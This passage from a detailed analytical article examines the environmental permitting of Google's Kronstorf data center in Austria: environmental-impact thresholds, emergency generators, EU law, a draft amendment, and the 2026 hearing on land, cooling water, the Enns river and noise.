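A real permit from Germany gives similar numbers. The Regierungspräsidium Darmstadt (2025) approved 60 diesel generators for a data center, with a total thermal input of up to 392 MW, or about 6.5 MW each. At 40 percent efficiency, they would produce 157 MW of electricity, slightly more than the first stage in Kronstorf may draw.

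The first stage's thermal input would exceed 200 MW whether the generators were 35 percent efficient (429 MW) or 45 percent efficient (333 MW). To stay below 200 MW, they would have to be more than 75 percent efficient, which no diesel engine is, or supply only about half of the hall. Operators usually install spare generators as well, which would raise the total.

If emergency generators counted, the first stage alone would therefore almost certainly exceed the threshold, and the full campus could exceed it six times over. The 2020 decision's figure of "more than 200 MW" was correct but gave little idea of the scale.

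The district authority probably did count the generators when it issued the trade permit. The EU emissions rules cover combustion installations with a thermal input of 50 MW or more, and nothing else in a data center is likely to make it an IPPC installation. The EIA act is a different law and may define its terms differently, but it is still odd that it doesn't count generators that probably qualify as a large combustion installation under the emissions rules.

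### The industrial park category

VIRUS also argued that the site exceeded the area threshold for industrial parks and objected that the province had not examined whether it was one. The 2020 decision does not mention industrial parks. But the threshold is 50 hectares, and Google's site is 2,271 square meters smaller. Counting the wells and pipes, which are mostly on other people's land, might bring the total above 50 hectares.

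A different project size would probably not have changed the result. The province of Upper Austria had dealt with the question in 2007, when Kronstorf wanted to rezone about 80 hectares for a very similar project. The act defines an industrial park as an area that several businesses use together. The province found that that project was not an industrial park, whatever its size, because only one business would use it. The parties, including the ombudsman, agreed the same day.

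Since 2023 the authorities also have to review individually any industrial park of 10 hectares or more that takes up previously unsealed land. Google's fields are well above that size, but an industrial park must by definition contain several businesses. Google's cloud customers would be unlikely to count, because they rent computing power over the internet and do not run businesses on the site.

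Rehm named two more types of project that might fit. Logistics centers need an EIA if they cover at least 10 hectares, but these are transport hubs, and hardly any goods pass through a data center once it is equipped. Urban development projects need one only if they cover at least 15 hectares and have more than 150,000 square meters of floor space. Three halls the size of the first would have less than 90,000.

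### Leopoldsdorf and the opposite answer

In September 2026 Lower Austria's EIA authority ruled differently on emergency generators. CloudHQ, an American company planning a data center of about 200 MW in Leopoldsdorf, had asked for a ruling, according to APA-OTS. The authority decided that the project needed an EIA because its generators would have a total thermal input of about 470 MW, according to News.at's *Weiterhin keine UVP für Google-Rechenzentrum Kronstorf nötig* (2026).

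A 200 MW data center in Lower Austria therefore needs an EIA, while a 500 MW campus in neighboring Upper Austria does not. Berlin's authorities take the same view as Lower Austria's. Schamschula reports that they required an EIA for a data center in the Marienpark business park because of its 40 engines, each with a thermal input of 7.1 MW, plus eight spares. However, German law expressly includes combustion engines in the relevant category, unlike the Austrian act.

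Environmental groups welcomed the result in Leopoldsdorf more than the reason for it. GLOBAL 2000 argued that a detail such as emergency power should not decide whether a data center needs an EIA. Schamschula warns that an EIA based on generators focuses on their noise and exhaust in rare emergencies and overlooks the electricity and water the data center uses every day. This is probably less of a problem in Austria than he fears, because the act treats everything that belongs to a project in space and purpose as part of it. The EIA in Leopoldsdorf should therefore cover the halls and the cooling too. But a company could avoid an EIA by replacing some of its diesel generators with batteries, even if its data center used just as much electricity.

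### The review of September 2026

Stefan Kaineder, the Green environment minister of Upper Austria, responded on September 16 by ordering his officials to re-examine the legal situation in Kronstorf and exhaust "every legal possibility" for a comprehensive assessment, according to MeinBezirk's *Google Datacenter* (2026). He argued that the need for an EIA should not depend on the province or on how an authority classifies individual pieces of equipment.

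Tips' *Kaineder lässt UVP-Verfahren für Kronstorf neu prüfen* reports that the residents' group BIRK called for a full assessment to be done soon. Markus Achleitner, the ÖVP economy minister, replied that politicians had to respect valid decisions by the authorities and pointed to the project's economic importance.

Kaineder announced the result on September 23. The 2020 decision is final and covers both the first stage and the expansion. The province cannot decide the same matter again unless the decisive facts or the relevant law change, and another province's different interpretation of the law does not count as such a change. No supreme court has yet ruled on how to classify large emergency generators at data centers, according to MeinBezirk's *UVP-Prüfung beendet* (2026).

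The campus can grow to 500 MW without changing the facts on which the province ruled, because Google's 2020 application already described the whole site, not only the first hall, and the province set no upper limit for the generators. By the province's reasoning, emergency generators do not count toward an EIA at any size. But if the full campus needed more than 6 million cubic meters of water a year, it would no longer be the project the province ruled on, and Volo zwei would probably need a new decision.

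Achleitner called the review an "Ehrenrunde mit Showcharakter", roughly an extra lap for show. He had a point, because a final decision is rarely overturned just because another authority disagrees, and Kaineder's legal experts could have quickly told him so. But two authorities had just given opposite answers to the same question, and an environment minister who had not checked would have looked negligent.

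Kaineder's position is awkward because he had been in the provincial government since January 2020, nine months before the decision, so the officials who made it probably already worked for him. This does not mean he influenced them or even knew about the case. An official signed the decision, and the applicant was a little-known company called Volo zwei.

### Can EU law still require an assessment?

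Rehm and Schamschula argue that EU law already requires an EIA, despite the gap in the Austrian act. Rehm says it requires one for every project that may have significant environmental effects. He adds that an authority that unlawfully omitted an assessment must remedy the omission, and that permits issued without one can be void.

The EU's EIA directive also lists the types of projects it covers. Projects in Annex I always need an EIA. For those in Annex II, member states can set thresholds or examine each case. Schamschula himself notes that data centers appear in neither annex. The argument therefore depends on fitting Kronstorf into another category, and two categories are serious candidates.

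One argument relies on Annex I of the EU's Environmental Impact Assessment Directive, which covers thermal power stations and other combustion installations with a heat output of at least 300 MW. If emergency generators count, the full campus would very probably exceed this figure, and Austria would have to require an assessment. But the European Court of Justice has not decided whether they count. A court that accepted Upper Austria's reading would reject the argument immediately.

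The other candidate is Annex II's category of urban development projects, which includes shopping centers and car parks. Irish authorities regularly use this category to examine data centers, according to Schamschula. He finds it a poor fit because it focuses on traffic and sealed soil rather than electricity. Its advantage for opponents of the Kronstorf project, however, is that the Court has already ruled on Austria's threshold.

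In a 1999 case against Ireland, the Court held that thresholds based only on size are not enough if they ignore a project's location and its combined effects with other projects. In a 2013 case about Salzburg airport, it rejected an Austrian threshold that required an EIA for airport expansions only if they added at least 20,000 flights a year. It also held that where a threshold violates the directive, the authorities have to examine for themselves whether the project could have significant effects. In a 2023 case about a high-rise project in Vienna, it rejected Austria's thresholds of 15 hectares and 150,000 square meters for urban development projects.

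If Kronstorf is an urban development project, the Austrian limits alone cannot rule out an EIA. The province would have had to examine the data center's likely effects, including its electricity and water use and the loss of farmland. The argument is reasonable, but a court would first have to accept that a fenced data center on farmland counts as "urban development".

The age of the decision is a bigger obstacle. In Wells, a 2004 case about an English quarry, the Court held that authorities must remedy a missing EIA, for example by suspending or revoking the permit. But they only have to do so within the limits of national procedural law, which include finality. Under the Austrian act, the authorities can declare a permit void within three years if the project lacked a required EIA. The trade permit of December 2025 would still be within that period, but the province first has to conclude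 that the project required an EIA.

Neighbors and recognized environmental organizations could appeal the screening decision within four weeks of its publication in 2020. The organizations already had this right when the Court ruled in 2015, in a case about a retail center in Klagenfurt, that such a decision cannot bind neighbors who had no right to contest it. Austria then extended the right to neighbors. No appeal is publicly known. A neighbor who read about a company called Volo zwei that autumn may not have realized it was Google, but this is hardly enough to reopen the case if the province published the decision properly.

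Schamschula is therefore too certain. EU law may well have required at least a case-by-case examination in 2020, but that does not mean anyone can enforce one now. The best opportunity is probably the pending trade permit for the two new halls. Neighbors or environmental organizations could object that the district authority has no right to decide without an EIA, and appeal if it rejects the objection. An administrative court could then ask the European Court of Justice how to treat emergency generators. This would probably take years, and the court could instead rely on the 2020 decision.

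The European Commission also opened infringement proceedings against Austria in 2025, partly because it considers Austria's EIA thresholds too high. If the Commission wins, Austria will have to amend its EIA act, but the judgment would not by itself cancel Google's permits.

### The draft law

Environment Minister Norbert Totschnig of the ÖVP sent a draft amendment for consultation on September 21, 2026, two days before Kaineder announced the result of his review. The draft is meant to speed up permits in general and would also put data centers on the list for the first time. New data centers with a connection capacity of at least 100 MW would need an EIA. In certain protected areas, the authorities would examine each case from 50 MW, according to MeinBezirk. Schamschula wrote in July that no EU country yet had a separate EIA category for data centers, so Austria could be the first.

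The Greens want a threshold of 50 MW throughout Austria. In *Zorba/Hammer zu UVP-Novelle* (Die Grünen, 2026), they called the draft a gift to American tech billionaires and cited experts who say it would not cover most data centers. This is true of the existing ones, which together have only about 100 MW by the industry's estimate, but a 50 MW threshold would exclude nearly all of them as well. The difference matters for projects built in stages, such as CloudHQ's in Leopoldsdorf. Its first stage has 70 MW, so on its own it would need an EIA under the Greens' proposal but not under the draft.

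Under the current act, a project below the threshold can still need an EIA if it and similar projects nearby reach the threshold together. Authorities ignore projects below a quarter of the threshold. Because the act has no category for data centers, authorities can hardly apply this rule to several of them in one area. The draft would create the category but weaken the rule, according to Die Grünen's *Hammer/Grüne zu UVP-Novelle* (2026). Lukas Hammer called this legally highly questionable because of the infringement proceedings.

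The draft may even be more lenient than Lower Austria's reading of the current act. If emergency generators count, a data center with full backup power needs an EIA from about 80 MW. A 90 MW data center would then need one because of its generators, but not under the draft's new category. The draft's effect will depend largely on whether the final law leaves the combustion plant category unchanged.

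GLOBAL 2000 (2026) welcomed the new category but also found the threshold too high. In July it had called for a moratorium on new data centers until all legal and political questions were settled, which is close to the occupiers' demand for a halt. With ÖKOBÜRO, it proposed making an EIA compulsory for all data centers from 50 MW. The two organizations also proposed lower thresholds, which they published in two slightly different versions. In Schamschula's study, an EIA is compulsory from 20 MW if a data center takes cooling water from rivers or groundwater or makes no substantial use of its waste heat. In the press release, both conditions must apply, which would cover fewer data centers.

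Rehm also wants the law to include criteria for approving or refusing a data center. Without them, an authority might document in detail how much electricity a data center will use and still have no clear grounds for limiting that use. The lack of criteria may matter more than whether the threshold is 50 or 100 MW, at least for very large projects, which would need an EIA in either case.

### Could the new law apply to Kronstorf?

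The consultation had ended by November 10, but the government had not sent a bill to parliament. No bill was publicly known in early December 2026.

Both the first stage and the two new halls would probably exceed either threshold. But a new category would not automatically apply to them. According to the province's review, the province could reassess the project after a change in the law only if transitional rules allowed it. Austrian lawmakers have often exempted projects whose permit procedures were already under way. Google applied for the new halls in July, so such an exemption would cover them.

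Parliament could require an EIA for every large data center that does not yet have its permits. Achleitner expects the permits for the new halls in the second half of 2027, so the law could take effect before then. Google would object that it had relied on the 2020 decision, but an applicant generally has a weaker claim to protection than a permit holder. Extending the rule to the first stage would be much harder, because that hall is already under construction with valid permits. Neither the ÖVP nor the SPÖ has much reason to risk a dispute with Google, since both support the project in Upper Austria.

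An EIA for the new halls might delay Google less than its supporters fear. The power line that the expansion needs will not be ready before 2032. Even an EIA that began in 2027 and took three years would finish before the line could deliver electricity.

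## The November 2026 hearing on land, water and noise

On Monday, November 16, 2026, residents of Kronstorf could put their objections to Google's two additional halls directly to the authorities. The hearing, in the municipality's Josef-Heiml-Halle, covered both the building permit and the trade permit that Google's subsidiary Volo zwei had applied for. According to trend, one hall would measure 290 by 100 meters, almost the same as the hall under construction, and the other 170 by 100 meters. Both would be 12 meters high.

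Noise took up most of the hearing. The agenda did not include an environmental impact assessment because the province had ruled in 2020 that the project did not need one. It also left out cooling water because Volo zwei already had a permit to take it from wells beside the Enns. The residents' group BIRK accused the authorities of rushing through the next permit before tests of those wells had ended.

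The authorities made no decision at the hearing and will issue their rulings in writing. Under Austrian law, neighbors generally lose the right to appeal unless they raise a valid objection by the end of the hearing. A valid objection has to concern their own rights, such as protection from noise or danger, so a neighbor cannot challenge the permit on the grounds that the data center uses too much electricity or farmland.

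### Land: 22 hectares or 70 football fields?

Volo zwei's figures for the first hall and the expansion together are the most detailed so far.

| Use | Hectares | Share of the site |
|---|---|---|
| Halls and offices | 8.2 | 17 percent |
| Cooling towers, generators and other equipment | 3.0 | 6 percent |
| Roads and paths | 10.8 | 22 percent |
| Unsealed land | 27.2 | 55 percent |

Google would therefore build on or pave 22 of about 49 hectares. The figure for buildings is credible, since the three halls alone cover about 7.5 hectares. Roads and paths would take up more land than the halls.

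Twenty-two hectares are about 31 football fields, less than half of the 70 that GLOBAL 2000 counted in APA-OTS.

The whole property is the better measure of lost farmland, though, because unsealed ground, such as the grass between a cooling tower and a fence, isn't farmed either. Unless Google leases part of the site back to farmers, agriculture loses all 49 hectares.

Some of the unsealed land also has a technical purpose. The trade permit that the Bezirkshauptmannschaft Linz-Land issued for the first stage describes two basins where rain from roofs and roads soaks into the ground. The larger is 4.3 meters deep and can hold the water from a storm expected once in a hundred years. The basins cannot replace the lost soil, but they will still let much of the rain reach the groundwater.

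The new halls also seem likely to use more power per hectare than the first. The first hall has up to 150 MW on 2.9 hectares, or about 51 MW per hectare. If the two new halls account for the other 350 MW, they will have about 76 MW per hectare. This would fit a shift toward AI chips, and Google would have to remove more heat per square meter.

### Two ways to cool a data center

In the first stage, water in a closed circuit will enter the server halls at 21.1 degrees Celsius and leave them at 36 degrees. A heat exchanger will then pass the heat to other water, which will run through cooling towers, where some of it will evaporate and carry the heat into the air. This evaporative cooling works because evaporating one liter takes as much heat as warming 58 liters by ten degrees.

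When the water evaporates, its minerals stay behind. The operator regularly drains and replaces part of the remaining water to keep the minerals from clogging the pipes. In Kronstorf, the drained water will flow back to the Enns.

In dry cooling, as in a car radiator, fans blow air past closed pipes, and no water evaporates. Air alone cannot cool the water below the outdoor temperature, so on a 33-degree summer day it could not bring the water down to the planned 21.1 degrees. Refrigeration machines would have to cool it the rest of the way, and they need electricity.

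Air cooling takes 10 percent more energy on average and about twice that on a hot day, Google's vice president for global infrastructure, Bikash Koley, says in Axios' *Google pushes water standards amid data center backlash*. About two-thirds of Google's data centers use evaporative cooling. The company argues that this can be better for the environment where water is not scarce, because it uses less electricity. That argument is reasonable for Kronstorf, which is beside a large Alpine river, especially because the site's power supply is disputed.

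The first stage will have twelve cooling towers, eleven running and one in reserve, each able to remove 16 MW of heat. Each tower's circuit carries 924 cubic meters of water an hour, which the servers warm by 14.9 degrees. That equals 16 MW, so the permit's figures are consistent. Eleven towers can remove 176 MW, enough for a hall that draws at most 150 MW. The full campus would need 32 towers of the same type running at full load.

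### How much water Google may take

The province set the limits in its water permit of February 7, 2025 (Oö. Landesregierung, *Kühlwasserentnahme und Kühlwasserableitung*, 2025). The averages below assume that Google uses its full annual limit.

| | Peak, liters per second | Average, liters per second | Million liters per day | Million cubic meters per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taken from the wells | 203 | 176 | 15.2 | 5.55 |
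| Returned to the Enns | 99 | 67 | 5.8 | 2.11 |
| Not returned | | 109 | 9.4 | 3.44 |

GLOBAL 2000's figure of about 200 liters per second is correct as a peak. Another figure in circulation, 17.5 million liters a day, assumes that the pumps run at this peak for 24 hours. The permit limits pumping to 15.2 million liters a day, which the pumps would reach after a little less than 21 hours at peak. The circulated figure is therefore 15 percent too high, a smaller exaggeration than the one about football fields.

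Both figures describe the water Google takes, and 38 percent of that may flow back. At 130 liters per person, the maximum loss of 9.4 million liters a day equals the household use of about 72,000 people, twenty times the population of Kronstorf. However, the wells draw on river water beside the Enns, not on the municipal drinking water supply.

Google consumed 7.2 billion gallons of fresh water worldwide in 2024, or about 27 million cubic meters. If Google used the Kronstorf permit in full, the site would consume about an eighth of that amount.

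### Is it enough for the full campus?

The permit also makes it possible to estimate how much heat Google can remove with this water. If all the water not returned evaporates, each liter carries off 2.45 megajoules, and no heat leaves in any other way, then 109 liters per second remove about 267 MW.

The first stage, at 150 MW, would evaporate 61 liters per second. If Google returned the same share of the water as in the permit, it would take about 99 liters per second from the wells, a little over half the permitted average.

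The full campus could need far more water than the permit allows. At 500 MW, it would evaporate 204 liters per second and withdraw about 329, or 28 million liters a day, almost twice the daily limit. Withdrawals over a full year would total 10.4 million cubic meters, above the 10 million threshold at which groundwater abstraction requires an EIA.

At an average load of 60 percent, however, the full campus would produce only 300 MW of heat. Cooling towers also warm the air directly, particularly in winter. If 15 percent of the heat left this way, evaporation would have to remove 255 MW, which the permit would just cover. Google could also drain less water from the towers and let the minerals become more concentrated, as long as the returned water stayed within the limits.

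The water limits are hardest to meet on hot days. The daily limit multiplied by 365 almost equals the annual limit, so Google cannot offset heavy use in July by using less in January. To run all three halls near full load on a hot afternoon, Google would need a larger permit or some dry cooling; otherwise, it would have to run fewer computers.

Water use was treated as settled at the hearing because a permit exists. That is legally correct, but the permit probably does not cover all the water the new halls could use. Google's application may already include a solution, such as dry cooling for some of the equipment. If so, residents have good reason to ask about it, since it would affect the noise.

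### Effects on the Enns

The Enns carries about 200 cubic meters of water per second on average in its lower reaches. Google's permitted peak is 0.1 percent of that, and the average loss is about 0.05 percent. In a dry spell with a flow of only 40 cubic meters per second, the peak would be 0.5 percent and the loss 0.3 percent, which is still too little to noticeably lower the river.

The environmental ombudsman, Martin Donat, had been more concerned that the returned cooling water would warm the dammed river. The water permit limits this water to 30 degrees. If 99 liters per second at that temperature entered a 4-degree river flowing at 40 cubic meters per second, the river would be about 0.06 degrees warmer after mixing. The difference would be smaller in summer, when the river is warmer.

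The effect is so small because evaporation carries nearly all the heat into the air, leaving only a few megawatts in the returned water. Donat's warning therefore looks exaggerated for the river as a whole. It could still be right near the outlet, because warm water mixes slowly in a dammed stretch and trout and grayling cope poorly with 30 degrees.

Water above 30 degrees may also comply with the limit for up to 72 minutes in each six-hour period the province assesses, because only 80 percent of the measurements in that period have to stay within the limit. Volo zwei has to measure the temperature at least once a minute, and report and explain any readings above 30 degrees.

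The returned water contains traces of the chemicals that keep the towers clean, although the permit describes it as polluted only by heat. Because 62 percent of the water evaporates, the rest also has about 2.6 times the original concentration of dissolved minerals. The province limits free chlorine to 0.3 milligrams per liter and sets limits for acidity, organic carbon and suspended solids. An accredited laboratory or expert has to test the water four times a year.

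### Groundwater

The wells collect bank filtrate, which is river water that has seeped through the gravel of the bank. One well already exists, and Volo zwei may drill three more. Pumping lowers the water level around a well, so river water flows in from one side and groundwater from the other. The share of each depends on the gravel and the pumping rate. If more groundwater than expected flows in, the level in neighboring wells could fall.

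The data center itself is more of a threat to the quality of the groundwater than to the amount. The first stage will store up to 792,000 liters of diesel in 36 tanks. The groundwater is about 37 meters below the surface and flows toward the Enns. The nearest drinking water wells and springs are almost a kilometer away, and the site is outside all water protection areas.

The tanks have double walls and leak detectors. Volo zwei also plans six monitoring wells, one upstream of the plant and five downstream. If a tank leaked, the downstream wells should show more hydrocarbons than the upstream one. But after the first year, the permit requires samples only once a year, so early warning of a leak will have to come from the detectors.

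### A cent per cubic meter for the river

In April, Google presented its fund for the Enns as new. An agreement recorded in the water permit shows that Volo zwei had promised money for the river at a hearing on November 30, 2020. The agreement was with holders of fishing rights there, including an angling club from Steyr. If this is the same fund, it had been promised before April, but the public didn't know about it.

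The sum in the agreement is 632,505 euros. Volo zwei calculated it from 30 years of operation and 2,108,356 cubic meters of returned water a year, which comes to one cent per cubic meter. The sum is about 0.01 percent of the 5 billion euros the campus could cost.

Half of the money is due when the first data center building goes into permanent operation. The other half is due when Volo zwei returns more than 700,000 cubic meters in a year, which the first stage could reach at an average load of about 60 percent. The provincial fisheries association or an applicant it nominates can propose projects, and the ombudsman decides which would noticeably improve the river. Volo zwei can object only if a payment would break the law. Any money still unspent after 30 years goes back to Volo zwei.

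To its credit, this arrangement gives Google little influence over which projects are chosen. The sum is modest, though. It might pay for a gravel bank or a reconnected side channel, but hardly for restoring a dammed river.

### Free heat that still costs money

When Google offered its waste heat for free in April, Vindobona wrote that only the local infrastructure to connect it was missing. But that connection would account for most of the cost, because Kronstorf itself could use very little of the heat and the rest would have to be piped elsewhere.

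The heat is also too cool for most district heating networks. Water leaves the servers at 36 degrees, while older networks need 70 degrees or more. A heat pump can raise the temperature, but it would use about one unit of electricity for every three units of waste heat. New buildings with underfloor heating, greenhouses and fish farms could use the heat more directly.

The data center will use a little of its waste heat to warm its offices. The heat pump for this will be about 160 kilowatts, a thousandth of the first stage's maximum power. Until that system works, an oil boiler may heat the offices for up to six months.

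Supplying the data center's heat to customers would also save water. Each megawatt they took would cut evaporation from the cooling towers by about 35,000 liters a day. But most customers would want the heat in winter, when losing that water affects the river least.

### What 36 decibels means

The decibel scale is logarithmic. An increase of 3 decibels means twice the sound power, so two identical fans are 3 decibels louder than one. An increase of 10 decibels means ten times the power, which most people hear as about twice as loud.

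Volo zwei forecast noise levels of 28 to 36 decibels by day and 27 to 35 at night for round-the-clock operation. These values presumably apply at the nearest homes, about 300 meters south of the site, but the report of the hearing does not give the location. The small difference between day and night makes sense because the cooling never stops. Volo zwei described the maximum as "between whispering and a refrigerator", which is a fair comparison. Even the highest value is below the 40-decibel limit that the World Health Organization recommended in 2009 for outdoor noise at night in Europe.

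People may hear the data center anyway. Background noise in the country can fall below 30 decibels on a quiet night. A steady hum also disturbs many people more than passing cars of the same average loudness. The usual noise measurement gives less weight to low tones, which pass through walls and windows more easily than high ones.

The forecast leaves little room for error. The trade permit gives a maximum sound power of 88 decibels for one of the large transformers in the first stage. Over open ground, one such transformer would produce about 30 decibels at 300 meters. Four would produce about 36 decibels, and the full campus will also have dozens of cooling towers. The forecast can still be right, because much of the equipment will be farther away and the halls will shield some of the homes. But it depends on quiet fans and effective shielding, which only measurements at the homes can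 confirm.

### Generator tests on weekdays

The forecast for round-the-clock operation may not include the emergency generators. The first stage will have 36, each with an electric output of about 2.9 MW. Together they produce 104 MW, so they could not supply the full 150 MW. At 40 percent efficiency, their thermal input is about 261 MW, which is below the 375 MW needed for full backup but above the 200 MW in the EIA act.

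Volo zwei has to test each generator every month, once for half an hour at low power and once for an hour at full power. Up to three generators may run at once in the short tests, but only one in the long ones. Tests are allowed from Monday to Friday between 9 a.m. and 4 p.m., except on public holidays.

With 36 generators, at least one would be running for a minimum of 530 hours a year, or about two hours every working day. If the number of generators grew in proportion to the campus's power, the tests would take almost 1,800 hours a year, slightly more than the permitted times allow. The authorities would then have to extend those times or let Google test several generators at full power at once, which would be louder. The tests are more likely than the hum of the cooling to disturb a neighbor who works nights and sleeps in the morning.

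### The pump tests and the fear of dry cooling

BIRK's main concern at the hearing was that Google would switch to dry cooling, which would be much louder, if the wells did not supply enough water for the river water cooling. The group said that pump tests would run until the end of the year. Google replied that the tests were complete but the results were not yet available.

A pump test shows how much water a well can supply and how far the water level around it falls. The water permit provides for testing in three steps, at 40, 70 and 88 liters per second, and Volo zwei has to report how the levels in neighboring wells react. The permit does not make clear whether these rates apply to each new well or to all three together. If they are combined rates, a successful test would confirm a supply of less than half the permitted peak. That would almost cover the first stage at full load, but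 not the full campus.

The province's permission for the tests ended on December 31, 2025, so any tests in 2026 would have needed an extension or a new permit. Neither is publicly known.

BIRK's fear about noise is physically well founded. Air absorbs much less heat when it only warms up than when it also takes up water vapor, so dry cooling needs more fans or faster ones. Tripling the number of identical fans would add about 5 decibels, raising the forecast maximum from 36 to 41. Faster fans would add more noise, as would the refrigeration machines needed in summer.

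But the district authority approved the first stage with evaporative cooling towers, and a switch to dry cooling would need a new permit and a new noise study if it could disturb the neighbors more. Google would also lose computing power. If dry cooling took 20 percent more electricity on a hot day, a hall already drawing 150 MW would have to shut down some of its computers to stay within its connection capacity. Google therefore has strong reasons of its own to make the wells work.

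BIRK's objection to the order of events is stronger. The accuracy of the noise forecast for the new halls depends on its assumption about the cooling, which the pump tests are meant to check. The authorities could wait for the results, or limit the permit to evaporative cooling and require a new procedure for any other method. Either would answer the objection without stopping the project.

### Where the permits stood in December 2026

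As of early December 2026, no decision on the two new halls was publicly known, and neither Google nor the province had published the pump test results. The expansion is taking longer than the first stage, which received its trade permit three days after its hearing. This fits Achleitner's forecast of permits in the second half of 2027.

Nobody can appeal against the expansion until the authorities decide. Once the district authority issues a trade permit, neighbors who objected in time will have four weeks to challenge it in the administrative court. Construction of the first stage continues in the meantime.

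The water permit lapses if Volo zwei does not finish the wells and pipes by December 31, 2027. The permitted quantities of water are provisional until the province inspects the finished system, so the province can still take the pump tests into account. The permit also depends on an agreement to use land belonging to Ennskraftwerke, which runs hydroelectric plants on the river. That agreement currently ends in 2032, the earliest year the power line for the full campus could be ready. If Ennskraftwerke extends it, Google may take water until the end of 2047 at the latest.
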